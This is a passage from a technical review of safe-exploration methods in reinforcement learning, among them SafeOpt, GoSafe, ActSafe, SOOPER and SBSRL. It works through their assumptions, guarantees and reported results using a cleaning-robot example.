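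Suppose 5 units remain and three critics predict 3, 4 and 9. The largest prediction exceeds the remaining units by 4, so the action keeps about 2 per cent of its weight. With the average of 5.3, it would keep about 72 per cent. The weight never reaches zero, so the agent can still try the action occasionally. But the critics' parameters are fixed by then, so a good outcome can change the estimate only through the history that the agent takes as input.

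The method achieved a higher return than the same agent without a shield on four of five benchmarks. On a simulated four-legged runner, return rose from 248 to 324 while cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. On HalfCheetah, cost fell by 81 per cent, but return also fell by 39 per cent, from 253 to 154. According to the study, this was probably because the model's predictions were least accurate there, which made the shield more cautious. The study lists as a general limitation that an overly pessimistic cost estimate can suppress useful actions with a high return.

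### Putting the caution in the policy update

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to the policy instead of the critic. It first finds a small change to the policy's parameters, within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence, that makes the policy worse. It then computes the direction of improvement from this worsened policy and updates the original policy in that direction.

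The effect depends on how rare an action is and how it turned out. Mani and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the policy draws actions from a normal distribution. With a worsening step of 0.1 standard deviations, an action 3 standard deviations from the mean moves the policy about 30 per cent more than in an ordinary update if it turned out badly, and about 24 per cent less if it turned out well. For the cleaning robot, a rare collision in the corridor would count for more than usual and a rare good trip for less, which would strengthen the hot stove effect.

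The reported results do not show such a loss. Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing algorithms and tested them on two navigation tasks and two walking tasks, with five seeds each. They report better safety, better reward or both throughout, which leaves open whether one sometimes improved while the other got worse. They tuned only SHAPO's settings and kept those of the original algorithms fixed, which gives SHAPO some advantage.

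Perturbing the critic alone in a similar way did not make exploration safer and sometimes increased cost. A critic's squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so increasing that error does not favor cautious estimates.

With a fixed worsening step, SHAPO becomes more pessimistic as the agent collects more data. By its formula, a divergence of 0.005 means planning for the worst 16 per cent of plausible policies after 100 independent samples, and for the worst 0.08 per cent after 1,000. Mani and colleagues also tried a step that shrinks as data accumulate, and it too outperformed the original algorithm.

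## Safe regions that do not connect

The pessimistic critics proposed by Bharadhwaj and colleagues and by Bethell and colleagues still let an agent sometimes exceed the cost limit while it learns. Someone tuning the controller of an expensive robot may want a stricter rule, under which the robot tries a setting only after there are enough data to certify it as safe. In the corridor example, that rule kept the robot out forever because it lacked data. But if similar settings have similar costs, trying one setting also narrows the range of possible costs for its neighbours, so the agent can work outwards from a setting it already knows is safe.

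### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) builds on this idea with an algorithm, SafeOpt. The algorithm chooses from a finite list of settings and receives one noisy measurement per trial. It predicts the cost of untried settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown cost as a random smooth curve and rules out more curves with each measurement. The model gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the cost of each setting, and σ is small near measured settings and large far from them. The pessimistic cost estimate is μ + √β σ, and the optimistic estimate is μ − √β σ.

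The safe set contains the settings that the present data certify as within the cost limit. It starts with one or more settings that the designer knows to be safe, even if they perform poorly. SafeOpt then adds a setting x′ if, for some x already in the set,

u(x) + L|x − x′| ≤ d,

where u(x) is the pessimistic cost estimate at x, L the steepest slope that the cost curve can have, and d the limit. The new setting is then within the limit even if the cost rises as steeply as possible all the way from x to x′.

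SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of settings inside the safe set. The first group contains settings that may be the best, because their optimistic reward is at least as high as the highest pessimistic reward in the set. The second contains settings that may widen the set, because a favourable measurement there would certify at least one new setting as safe. SafeOpt tries the setting from either group with the widest interval between its optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

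Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a greedy rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest optimistic reward. On 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average, because the greedy rule sometimes did not try less promising settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum. They also ran both rules on recorded data from rats with spinal injuries, where the settings were positions of stimulating electrodes and a bad choice was often painful. Both rules explored a large part of the positions they could safely reach, while an algorithm without a safety rule soon chose an unsafe one.

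### What the theorem covers

In the original version of SafeOpt, one function f measures both reward and safety, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. Later versions separate the two. The theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes that

- f has a slope of at most L,
- the designer knows an upper bound on the norm of f, a measure of how rough the function is,
- the measurement errors are bounded and average zero,
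- the starting set S₀ is not empty and all its members are safe.

For any accuracy ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, two statements then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting that SafeOpt tries is safe, and after a finite number of trials the setting x̂ that it recommends satisfies

f(x̂) ≥ max f(x) − ε, with the maximum over all x in R̄_ε(S₀).

Here R̄_ε(S₀) is the reachable safe set, which contains every setting that an algorithm can certify as safe by expanding step by step from S₀ if it can learn each value only to within ε. The theorem therefore guarantees a setting that is nearly optimal within that set, but it guarantees nothing about better safe settings outside it.

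The guarantee also needs a very wide margin. The proof sets the margin at √β standard deviations, with β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where B is the bound on the squared norm, t is the trial number and γ measures how much t trials can reveal. Even with γ = 1 and B = 0, the margin at the tenth trial with δ = 0.05 would be about 211 standard deviations, while robot experiments generally use between one and two.

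Designers also rarely have a way to find B for an unknown function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently ensure safety in practice if they rely on such a bound. It proposes a variant that instead certifies settings using bounds on the slope and the measurement error, which engineers can estimate more easily.

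### A barrier at 2.5

Suppose that the cleaning robot's steering has one adjustable gain, x, between 0 and 5. The cost of a trip is the largest distance in centimetres that the robot strays from its planned line, and the limit is 5. The robot is more useful at a high gain, with a reward of 2x. The true cost, which the robot does not know, has this shape:

| Gain x | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
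| Cost | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The cost is linear between these points, so its steepest slope is 2. Gains between 2 and 3 break the limit. The best gain is 5, which has a reward of 10 and the lowest cost. The gain is set in software, so the robot could switch from 0 to 5 without passing through the values in between.

The robot is programmed with two facts: a gain of 0 is safe, and the slope of the cost is at most 2. It measures cost without error. If it tries a gain and measures a cost c, every gain within (5 − c)/2 of that one is certain to be safe.

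| Gain tried | Measured cost | Certified distance | Safe set now ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1.75 | 4.75 | 0.125 | 1.875 |

Every trial halves the remaining distance to 2. At 2 the cost equals the limit and the certified distance is zero, so the safe set never extends past 2. The robot ends up with a reward of almost 4 and never tries the gain of 5. If it could learn each cost only to within 0.2, the safe set would end at 1.8.

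Changing the slope bound L does not help. A cautious choice of L = 4 would make the safe set grow more slowly towards the same point. With L = 0.5, which is too small, the agent would certify everything up to 4 as safe after its first measurement, including the peak at 2.5, where the cost is 6.

Further measurements at gains between 0 and 2 do not help either. A second robot could have the same cost up to a gain of 2, after which its cost keeps rising at a slope of 2, reaching 11 at a gain of 5. Trials between 0 and 2 give identical results for both robots, so no algorithm can use them to determine which robot it controls. Even after a thousand trips at a gain of 2, the cost at a gain of 5 could be anywhere from 0 to 11. This uncertainty is epistemic, since a single trial at 5 would resolve it, but the safety rule forbids the only trials that would reduce it. By contrast, the corridor robot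 under the running-average rule could have corrected its record with a few more permitted trips.

This is why Sui and colleagues measure SafeOpt against the best reachable setting rather than the global optimum. Ten years later, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) has the same restriction. It proves safety for several kinds of measurement noise, but near-optimality only within the reachable safe set. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describe the same limit for sets of safe policies under learned dynamics.

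To get from 2 to 5, the robot needs knowledge from outside the safe set, a way to stop a trial that goes wrong, or permission to take a risk.

### Agents that have to travel

SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has certified, but a moving agent has to pass through other states to reach a new one. If x in the example were a position along a passage, the robot would have to cross the stretch between 2 and 3 to reach 5, even if it knew that 5 was safe.

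Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. It assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but does not know which states are safe. A new state has to pass three tests before the agent may enter it:

- the slope rule certifies it as safe,
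- the agent can reach it in one step from a state in the current safe set,
- from there, the agent can get back to the current safe set through certified states.

The return test prevents the agent from entering a safe state where every further action is unsafe. It also shrinks the reachable safe set by ruling out good places that the agent could safely enter but not safely leave, even if the task does not require it to leave.

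SafeMDP is designed to explore everything it safely can, not to find the highest reward. Turchetta and colleagues prove that with high probability it never enters an unsafe state, and that after finitely many measurements its safe set contains every state reachable with values known to within ε. The set then contains only states that perfect measurements could have certified as safe.

A test of SafeMDP used a simulated rover and height data from Mars, covering an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the program set the limit at 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. The rover was not given the heights in advance. One corner of the area held a hill too steep to climb, and another held a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

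In 525 iterations, the rover using SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and kept out of the crater. A version without the return test soon ended up in a state with no safe path to its next target. A second version checked for a way back but ignored the slope limit, so it treated every place as one it could return from, drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. A third version measured the most uncertain safe place instead of favouring places that could widen the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

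Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 in this test instead of using the value from their theorem. This gives a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is correct, the true value is worse than the pessimistic estimate in about 8 per cent of cases, so the five-degree cushion probably helped keep the rover safe.

### Trying a distant setting with a backup ready

SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event, in which it picks a setting and receives a result. But a trial on a real robot takes time, so a computer can watch the robot and switch to another controller before anything breaks. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) used this to search beyond the safe set that SafeOpt can reach.

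GoSafe first runs ordinary SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state. When SafeOpt stops making progress, GoSafe runs certified controllers from other starting states to learn where they still keep the robot safe. It then tries uncertified settings far from the safe set. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a known controller can keep it safe, GoSafe switches to that controller and marks the trial as interrupted. If the trial ends without a switch, the setting was safe, and SafeOpt restarts from that setting.

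In the steering example, the robot would set off with a gain of 5, ready to switch to a low gain. It would stray by only 1 centimetre and would not need to switch as long as it stayed among familiar states. This one measurement certifies every gain within (5 − 1)/2 = 2 of the new setting, so the robot could then use the whole safe region from 3 to 5. The second robot, whose cost at a gain of 5 is 11, would start to swerve and switch back before it strayed by 5 centimetres, so the attempt would interrupt one trip.

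GoSafe is guaranteed to find the global optimum even if the safe settings are not connected, provided that the robot, under the best controller, never touches the border of the states from which GoSafe can learn to rescue it. Nobody can check this condition in advance without knowing the robot's dynamics. For example, a gain of 5 might make the robot turn faster than it ever has, and the computer would then interrupt every trial at that gain, even though the robot would have stayed close to its line.

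### The pendulum that never fell

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. They tuned two controller gains. The pole and the arm each had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position.

SafeOpt ran for 20 iterations in the first safe area, and GoSafe then spent 100 iterations learning which states it could recover from. In the global search that followed, the backup controller had to end most trials early. GoSafe eventually found a second safe area, where the best controller was slightly better than the best one in the first. The pole did not fall in any run.

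The comparison algorithm was expected improvement with constraints (EIC), which avoids likely failures but permits them. EIC found a similarly good controller after 28 iterations in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe therefore needed more than 100 additional iterations to avoid those failures, which is worthwhile for a fragile robot but not for a pole that someone can stand up again. EIC also assumed a smoother function than GoSafe did, which let it explore faster, so the speed comparison is not quite fair.

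When the backup controller took over, Baumann and colleagues recorded a reward of 0 and a safety margin of 0 and fed both into the Gaussian process. Some of these trials might have ended well, in which case the zeros make the setting and its neighbours look worse than they are. One early collision had a similar effect on the corridor, but here the bad record comes from a precaution rather than bad luck. GoSafe partly corrects for this by rechecking interrupted trials as the safe set grows, and it may repeat a trial that it would no longer interrupt.

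### Collecting backups along the way

GoSafe has a stage for learning which states it can recover from, which becomes impractical when more than about three numbers describe the state. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes this stage. If a controller completes a trial safely, it is also safe when started from any state along the way, however the robot got there. Each safe trial therefore yields a list of states for which that controller can serve as a backup.

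During a distant trial, GoSafeOpt looks for a stored pair of a backup controller and a state x_s that satisfies

m ≥ L_x(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ).

Here m is the backup's certified safety margin, x is the current state, L_x is the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink as the state changes, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement. If no pair qualifies, the backup with the largest remaining margin takes over.

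In the steering example, a gain of 0 gives a deviation of 3, and the limit is 5, so the margin is 2. Let L_x be 1 and Ξ be 0.3. At a distance of 1.5 from the nearest state recorded with that gain, the sum is 1.8, which is below the margin, so the trial continues. At a distance of 1.8, the sum is 2.1, which exceeds the margin, so the robot switches with 0.2 of the margin left.

The proof that GoSafeOpt is safe relies on the assumptions behind SafeOpt and also requires the designer to know L_x and Ξ. It treats the robot's movement as deterministic, so it doesn't cover hazards like the guard's random appearances in the maze. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator to find plausible ranges for most of their parameters.

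The guarantee also requires a constraint that holds at each moment, such as a minimum distance from a wall, rather than a limit on the total cost of a trip. If the total is limited to 25, a trial that costs 20 and a backup that costs 10 would each comply alone but together exceed the limit. The guarantee therefore does not carry over directly to constrained Markov decision processes, which limit accumulated cost. Including accumulated cost in the state would give the constraint the required form, but the robot would then also need backups for different levels of accumulated cost.

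The optimality theorem states that GoSafeOpt gets within ε of the global optimum if, at some point, its safe set contains settings from which step-by-step expansion leads to that optimum. The global search still has to land in the right region first. Sukhija and colleagues prove that SafeOpt can meet this condition later only if it already meets it at the start.

### Results on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tuned controllers for a seven-jointed Franka robot arm, first in simulation, with 20 runs of 200 iterations each. In one task the arm had to reach a target position, and a systematic search over the two adjustable parameters showed that the safe settings formed separate regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and hardly improved on its first controller. GoSafeOpt reached the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value from the search, well inside its tolerance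 of 0.1. On average 99.9 per cent of its trials were safe, which means about four failures in 4,000. The failures occurred during step-by-step expansion, not during distant trials with a backup.

In a path-following task with four parameters, GoSafeOpt and a version of SafeOpt for larger problems both had no unsafe trials, but GoSafeOpt found better controllers. EIC performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but had more than 15 unsafe trials on average.

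On the real arm, the task was to follow a path beside a wall, with three gains to tune. Both algorithms stayed safe in all three runs of 50 iterations, and GoSafeOpt again found the better controller. But Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real arm has separate safe regions. The search started at 0.6, and two of the best gains were 1.2, the highest value allowed. If a chain of safe settings connects the starting point to the best gains, SafeOpt might have reached the same controller with more iterations, and GoSafeOpt would just be faster. The simulated reaching task is therefore much stronger evidence that a backup lets an agent cross a gap between safe regions.

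### Outside knowledge and accepted risk

A backup controller cannot help if a trial cannot be interrupted, as with a single dose of a drug. In such cases, data from a similar task may help. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Dünnbier and colleagues (2025) explain theoretically why a method that learns from one task alone cannot move between disconnected safe regions. A Gaussian process has low uncertainty about safety only near its data, so the method leaves a distant safe region unexplored. Their method adds plentiful stored data from a related source task. In their experiments, it explored several separate safe regions and needed less data from the new task.

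For the cleaning robot, the source could be an older robot with a similar barrier near 2.5 and little deviation at high gains. Its data could certify a gain of 5 before the first trial. But trials between 0 and 2 cannot show whether the new robot resembles the old one beyond the barrier, so the designer has to justify this assumption another way.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts some risk instead. Its algorithm, HdSafeBO, uses an optimistic estimate of safety, which lets it search separate safe regions without certifying a chain of settings between them. The practical justification is that in many applications, prior knowledge has already narrowed the search so far that even random choices are often safe.

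HdSafeBO still has a guarantee for each trial, but the guarantee is weak if the estimate is truly optimistic. With an optimistic margin of one standard deviation, a setting that only just passes has about a 16 per cent chance of being safe. Guaranteeing 90 per cent would require a pessimistic margin of about 1.3 standard deviations, and the algorithm would again tend to reject distant settings where it has no data.

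## Agents that learn a model of the world and plan for its errors

SafeOpt and its successors tune a handful of controller gains. A neural-network policy can have hundreds of thousands of parameters, far too many to certify as safe one neighbouring setting at a time. The agent can instead learn a model of the dynamics. Each trajectory then provides data about every policy that passes through the same states, including policies the agent has never run. The model will be wrong where data are scarce, so the agent has to allow for the model's errors when planning.

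### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

Four recent algorithms allow for errors in the model in much the same way. They use a pessimistic cost estimate to decide which policies the agent may run. Among those, they favour policies that could bring a high reward or a lot of information.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a cost limit of 5 and can take one of three routes. Its model is too uncertain to predict each route's exact cost, so it predicts a range.

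| Route | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1 to 2 | 5 to 6 |
| Corridor | 2 to 5 | 4 to 10 |
| Loading bay | 3 to 9 | 6 to 14 |

A purely pessimistic robot rules out the loading bay, which could cost 9. It then takes the detour, whose lowest possible reward is 5, over the corridor, whose lowest is 4. A purely optimistic robot takes the loading bay because the cost could be as low as 3 and the reward as high as 14. A robot that is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward also rules out the loading bay, but it takes the corridor, which has a higher possible reward than the detour. If the ranges are correct, this trip stays within the cost limit. It also narrows the ranges for the corridor, whereas the pessimistic robot takes the detour every day and learns nothing about the corridor.

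The combined robot is not allowed to enter the loading bay until the bay's highest possible cost falls to 5. But if the bay has the same smooth floor as the corridor, trips through the corridor also improve the model's predictions for the bay. The combination fails if every route could exceed the limit, so all four algorithms need at least one policy that the designer knows is safe.

All four come largely from ETH Zurich, and Andreas Krause, one of SafeOpt's designers, worked on each. So their own designers made the comparisons between them.

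### Exploring first and collecting reward later

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, presented an algorithm, ActSafe, that knows the reward and cost of each step but not the dynamics. After n episodes, it treats a model f as plausible if

|μₙ(s, a) − f(s, a)| ≤ βₙσₙ(s, a)

for every state, every action and every coordinate of the state. Here μₙ is the mean prediction, σₙ the epistemic uncertainty and βₙ the width of the margin. If the mean prediction is that a push moves the robot 50 centimetres, with σ = 5 and β = 2, then any model that predicts between 40 and 60 is plausible. A model that fails this test after any episode stays excluded.

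The pessimistic cost P(π) of a policy is its highest expected cost under any plausible model. ActSafe starts from a set of safe policies and adds a policy π if, for some π′ already in the set,

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much more π can cost than π′, given how differently the two act. D has the same role as the slope term in SafeOpt.

In the expansion phase, ActSafe ignores reward and runs the policy in the safe set whose predicted path passes through the most uncertainty. It predicts each path with the plausible model that gives the largest total uncertainty. The data from these runs rule out some models, which can lower the pessimistic cost estimates and let more policies into the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to the reward phase and looks for the policy in the set with the highest reward.

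The theorem of As and colleagues assumes that

- the dynamics and the cost change at a limited rate, and all policies are continuous,
- the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step,
- the starting set contains at least one policy, and all its members are safe,
- the dynamics satisfy a bound on their roughness, of the kind SafeOpt requires.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs then has an expected cost within the limit. After n* episodes, it can also find a policy within ε of the best one in the reachable safe set after H expansion steps. The required number of episodes satisfies

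n*/(Γβ⁴) ≥ (H + 1)T⁶K/ε²,

where T is the number of steps per episode, Γ measures how much n* episodes can reveal about the dynamics, and K collects the remaining constants. In episodes of 1,000 steps, T⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore shows that exploration ends, but it does not help a designer decide how long to explore.

As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement for continuous states and actions. Their practical version admits any policy whose expected cost is within the limit under all currently plausible models, without requiring a similar policy in the safe set. They describe this rule as more conservative, but it can admit policies that the original would not, such as one that acts very differently from all the others and still passes only through well-known states. Such a policy is still safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible models.

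### What ActSafe loses without its parts

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian-process models on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that planned only with the mean prediction incurred costs, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm without a safety rule. Both reached a higher reward than ActSafe, so pessimism made exploration safe but reduced performance somewhat.

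To test active exploration, As and colleagues made three camera-based navigation tasks harder by removing most of the rewards that guide the robot towards its goal. A greedy version of ActSafe, which collected data only by seeking reward, did much worse than ActSafe on all three. Sui and colleagues had also found that a greedy rule can get stuck. ActSafe exceeded the cost limit once.

The safety rule can speed up exploration. On a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned enough in a million exploration steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX took longer because it also spent time in unsafe states, while ActSafe had a smaller area to explore. The smaller area is an advantage only if it contains the good states.

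On the standard camera-based navigation tasks, ActSafe exceeded the limit far less than earlier algorithms but earned slightly less reward than the best of them, LAMBDA. Some of this safety comes from its log-barrier optimiser. When As and colleagues replaced it with a Lagrangian method, the agent exceeded the limit during training, even with the same initial data.

In another test, the agent trained in one simulation and continued in a second with different motor strength and floor friction. Without pessimism and the log barrier, it did not always stay within the limit after the change. Pessimism sometimes reduced reward.

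### A cautious policy that can take over

ActSafe may earn little reward while it explores, and the designer has to fix the length of the exploration phase in advance. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, explores and pursues reward at the same time. It relies on a cautious prior policy that stays within the limit under every model plausible at the start. A designer can train this policy in a simulator or on stored data.

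Finding the most costly plausible model is a hard search problem. SOOPER avoids it by planning with the mean prediction and adding a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step:

c(s, a) + λσₙ(s, a).

Here λ weights the penalty and is not the Lagrange multiplier on cost. If λ is large enough, the total is at least as high as the expected cost under the worst plausible model. SOOPER uses this total to estimate Q̄(s, a), the pessimistic cost of taking one action and then following the prior policy.

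During a real episode, the task policy, which is the one that SOOPER is training, may act as long as

cost so far + γᵗQ̄(s, a) < d,

where t is the number of steps taken and γ discounts later costs. Otherwise the prior policy acts. Suppose the robot reaches the corridor with a cost of 1 so far and a limit of 5. The model predicts a further cost of 2 if it enters and then follows the prior policy, and the uncertainty penalty adds 3. Ignoring the discount, the sum is 6, so the prior policy takes over and the robot turns away. If later data cut the penalty to 1.5, the sum is 4.5 and the robot may enter.

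SOOPER adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of the backup, so it can enforce a limit on total cost, which GoSafeOpt could not. This limit is stricter than a limit on average cost, because a policy with an acceptable average can still lose control in an unlucky episode.

### How SOOPER escapes early caution

SOOPER trains the task policy in simulated episodes generated by its learned model. A simulated episode ends where the prior policy would take over, and the task policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still collect. If the prior policy would collect a reward of 6 from the corridor entrance and a permitted crossing would bring 10, the task policy learns to avoid triggering the takeover. The cost limit only determines where simulated episodes end, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can do the training.

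The task policy also receives a bonus proportional to σₙ at each step. This rewards it for visiting uncertain places, but uncertainty also makes an early hand-over more likely. The robot goes as far into an unfamiliar area as the rule allows and records what happens. The new data reduce σₙ there, so the robot can go a little further on the next trip.

The running-average robot had no reason to return to the corridor after an early collision. A robot using SOOPER has a reason to return because it lacks data, and the penalty shrinks as data accumulate. If the corridor's cost really is too high, the predicted cost stays high after the penalty has shrunk, and the prior policy continues to take over. But the robot will also stay out of a good corridor if data from the approach don't help it predict the cost inside, or if the prior policy has no low-cost way back out.

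Under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, SOOPER stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. A second theorem shows that its total regret over N episodes, the reward lost compared with the best permitted policy, is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N. If Γ were constant, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on the average loss. But Γ grows with the data, and the bound ensures that the average loss approaches zero only when Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). Unlike ActSafe's theorem, this one also covers the reward lost during learning.

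The theorem compares SOOPER with the best permitted policy overall, not only the best one in a reachable safe set. This requires the prior policy's future cost to satisfy a bound from every state, not just from the usual starting points.

### From simulation to a race car

The SOOPER study used five simulated tasks in which the dynamics changed after the prior policy had finished training. SOOPER was the only algorithm that stayed within the limit on all five. Where another algorithm also stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. The other algorithms included SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and two standard methods for constrained problems. The two standard methods started from the same prior policy but could not fall back on it, so their violations are weak evidence about the value of optimism.

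SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it learned from camera images and when its prior policy came from two million stored steps of a navigation task. The cost estimates in these simulations were generally averages over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. In five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

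### Complying in every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticises SOOPER's cost penalty because it can make an agent too cautious, and its exploration bonus because it needs careful tuning. The paper's algorithm, SBSRL, draws M models at random from a Gaussian process and requires each policy to keep its predicted cost within the limit in all of them. If three models predict costs of 3, 4 and 6 and the limit is 5, SBSRL rejects the policy, even though the average of 4.3 is within the limit. After each episode, SBSRL adjusts the sampled models to fit the margins around the new data. If they then predict 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the policy can pass.

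The proof requires at least one sampled model to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. SBSRL lowers the cost limit slightly to allow for this remaining gap. To find such a model with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where k is the number of coordinates in the state, B bounds how far the true dynamics depart from the initial model, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ(ζ) = 3, one coordinate requires about 440 models and four coordinates require about 1.5 billion. The study calls the bound a conservative worst case and reports that far fewer models are enough in practice.

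SBSRL has no exploration bonus. While exploring, it runs the most rewarding certified policy whose total uncertainty along the predicted trajectory reaches a set minimum. When no certified policy reaches that minimum, exploration ends and SBSRL chooses the most rewarding certified policy. This final policy is nearly optimal among those that a continuous path of safe policies connects to the start. The safety margin can break such a path, because the algorithm cannot cross between two safe regions if their only link satisfies the safety constraint by less than the margin.

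On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached a good policy faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration. A version that applied the limit only to the mean prediction exceeded the limit on both the pendulum and cart-pole tasks. In a similar race-car test with three training runs, SBSRL improved on a policy trained from recorded trips and stayed safe, while a version that used only the average cost prediction had higher costs.

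### Learning only what good behaviour needs

A robot that already has a good route may not need to know the rest of the building. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, used this idea to decide when exploration can stop. Their algorithm, SageDynX, compares two plans. The optimistic plan has the highest reward possible under any plausible model in which it is safe. The pessimistic plan is safe under all plausible models, and SageDynX uses a lower bound on its reward. Exploration stops when

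pessimistic reward ≥ optimistic reward − Kε,

where Kε is the loss that the designer accepts. Suppose the cleaning robot has a plan worth at least 9.8, no plausible plan is worth more than 10, and the accepted loss is 0.3. It can then stop, even if it has never seen the basement.

SageDynX also works without resets. The other three algorithms learn in episodes and need the robot returned to a starting state after each one. SageDynX learns in one continuous run and always keeps a plan that leads back to a known safe set under every plausible model. It can plan its next move from where it is, without returning to that set after each measurement. Its constraints apply at every step, whereas the other three limit the expected total cost of an episode.

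SageDynX explores by picking a safe plan that reaches a poorly known state under at least one plausible model. That model may be wrong, so the robot may not get there. If it ends up far from the predicted path, the difference provides new data about the dynamics. If it stays close, it reaches the poorly known state or comes near enough to learn from it.

Long-range predictions can be very uncertain. If small differences grow by up to 10 per cent per step, an error made at every step can accumulate to about 1,160 times its size after 50 steps. Prajapat and colleagues note that their bound on exploration time can grow exponentially with the planning horizon when the dynamics amplify differences. The proof for SageDynX assumes that the robot already has an accurate model of the dynamics inside the safe set.

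Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone that followed a heart-shaped path and a simulated racing car, with ten runs per task. They compared it with a method that did not learn and one that explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before trying to follow the path. SageDynX's total deviation from the best possible path was about a tenth of that of the other two methods. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough to steer while driving.

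### When neural networks replace calibrated models

All of these safety proofs depend on a calibrated model, one whose margins contain the true dynamics everywhere with high probability. A Gaussian process provides such margins if the designer knows a bound on the roughness of the dynamics, which is as hard to find here as it was for SafeOpt. Even in its Gaussian-process tests, ActSafe departed from the theory by checking only a finite number of sampled paths instead of all plausible models, and by penalising violations instead of ruling them out.

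When ActSafe uses neural networks, it treats the members of an ensemble as its plausible models. The true dynamics will almost never match one of them exactly, so the proof no longer applies. ActSafe also replaces the search for the worst model with a penalty on disagreement among the members, whose weight is a tuning parameter. In the camera-based tests, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without having to respect the limit. According to As and colleagues, safety is impractical for a network that starts with random weights and no prior knowledge.

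SBSRL's bound on the number of models does not apply to an ensemble either. Its proof relies on random draws from a Gaussian process, while an ensemble has only a few networks. SageDynX used Gaussian processes in its tests, so its tests were closer to its theory.

With neural networks, SOOPER keeps one useful safeguard, because its hand-over rule includes the cost so far, which is measured and needs no model. The rest of the rule still depends on the ensemble. If the ensemble's members share an error, SOOPER adds almost no penalty and may hand over too late. The exploration bonus is small for the same reason, so the agent has little incentive to collect the data that would reveal the error.

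## Simulated driving and the limits of uncertainty estimates

COX-Q, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, as SOOPER and ORAC do. Like ORAC, it has no model of the dynamics and explores by shifting the policy's mean action. It adds two rules, one for the direction of the shift and one for its length, that are meant to keep the cost of exploring within the limit.

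### When reward and cost pull apart

At each step, COX-Q computes g_r, the direction in which the optimistic reward estimate rises fastest, and g_c, the corresponding direction for the optimistic cost estimate. While the mean predicted cost is within the limit, the exploration policy follows g_r alone. When the mean exceeds the limit, COX-Q starts from g_r − λg_c, which weighs reward against cost. If the reward estimate rises steeply enough, this combination can still point towards higher cost. COX-Q therefore considers only directions in which the reward estimate does not fall and the cost estimate does not rise, and takes the one closest to g_r − λg_c.

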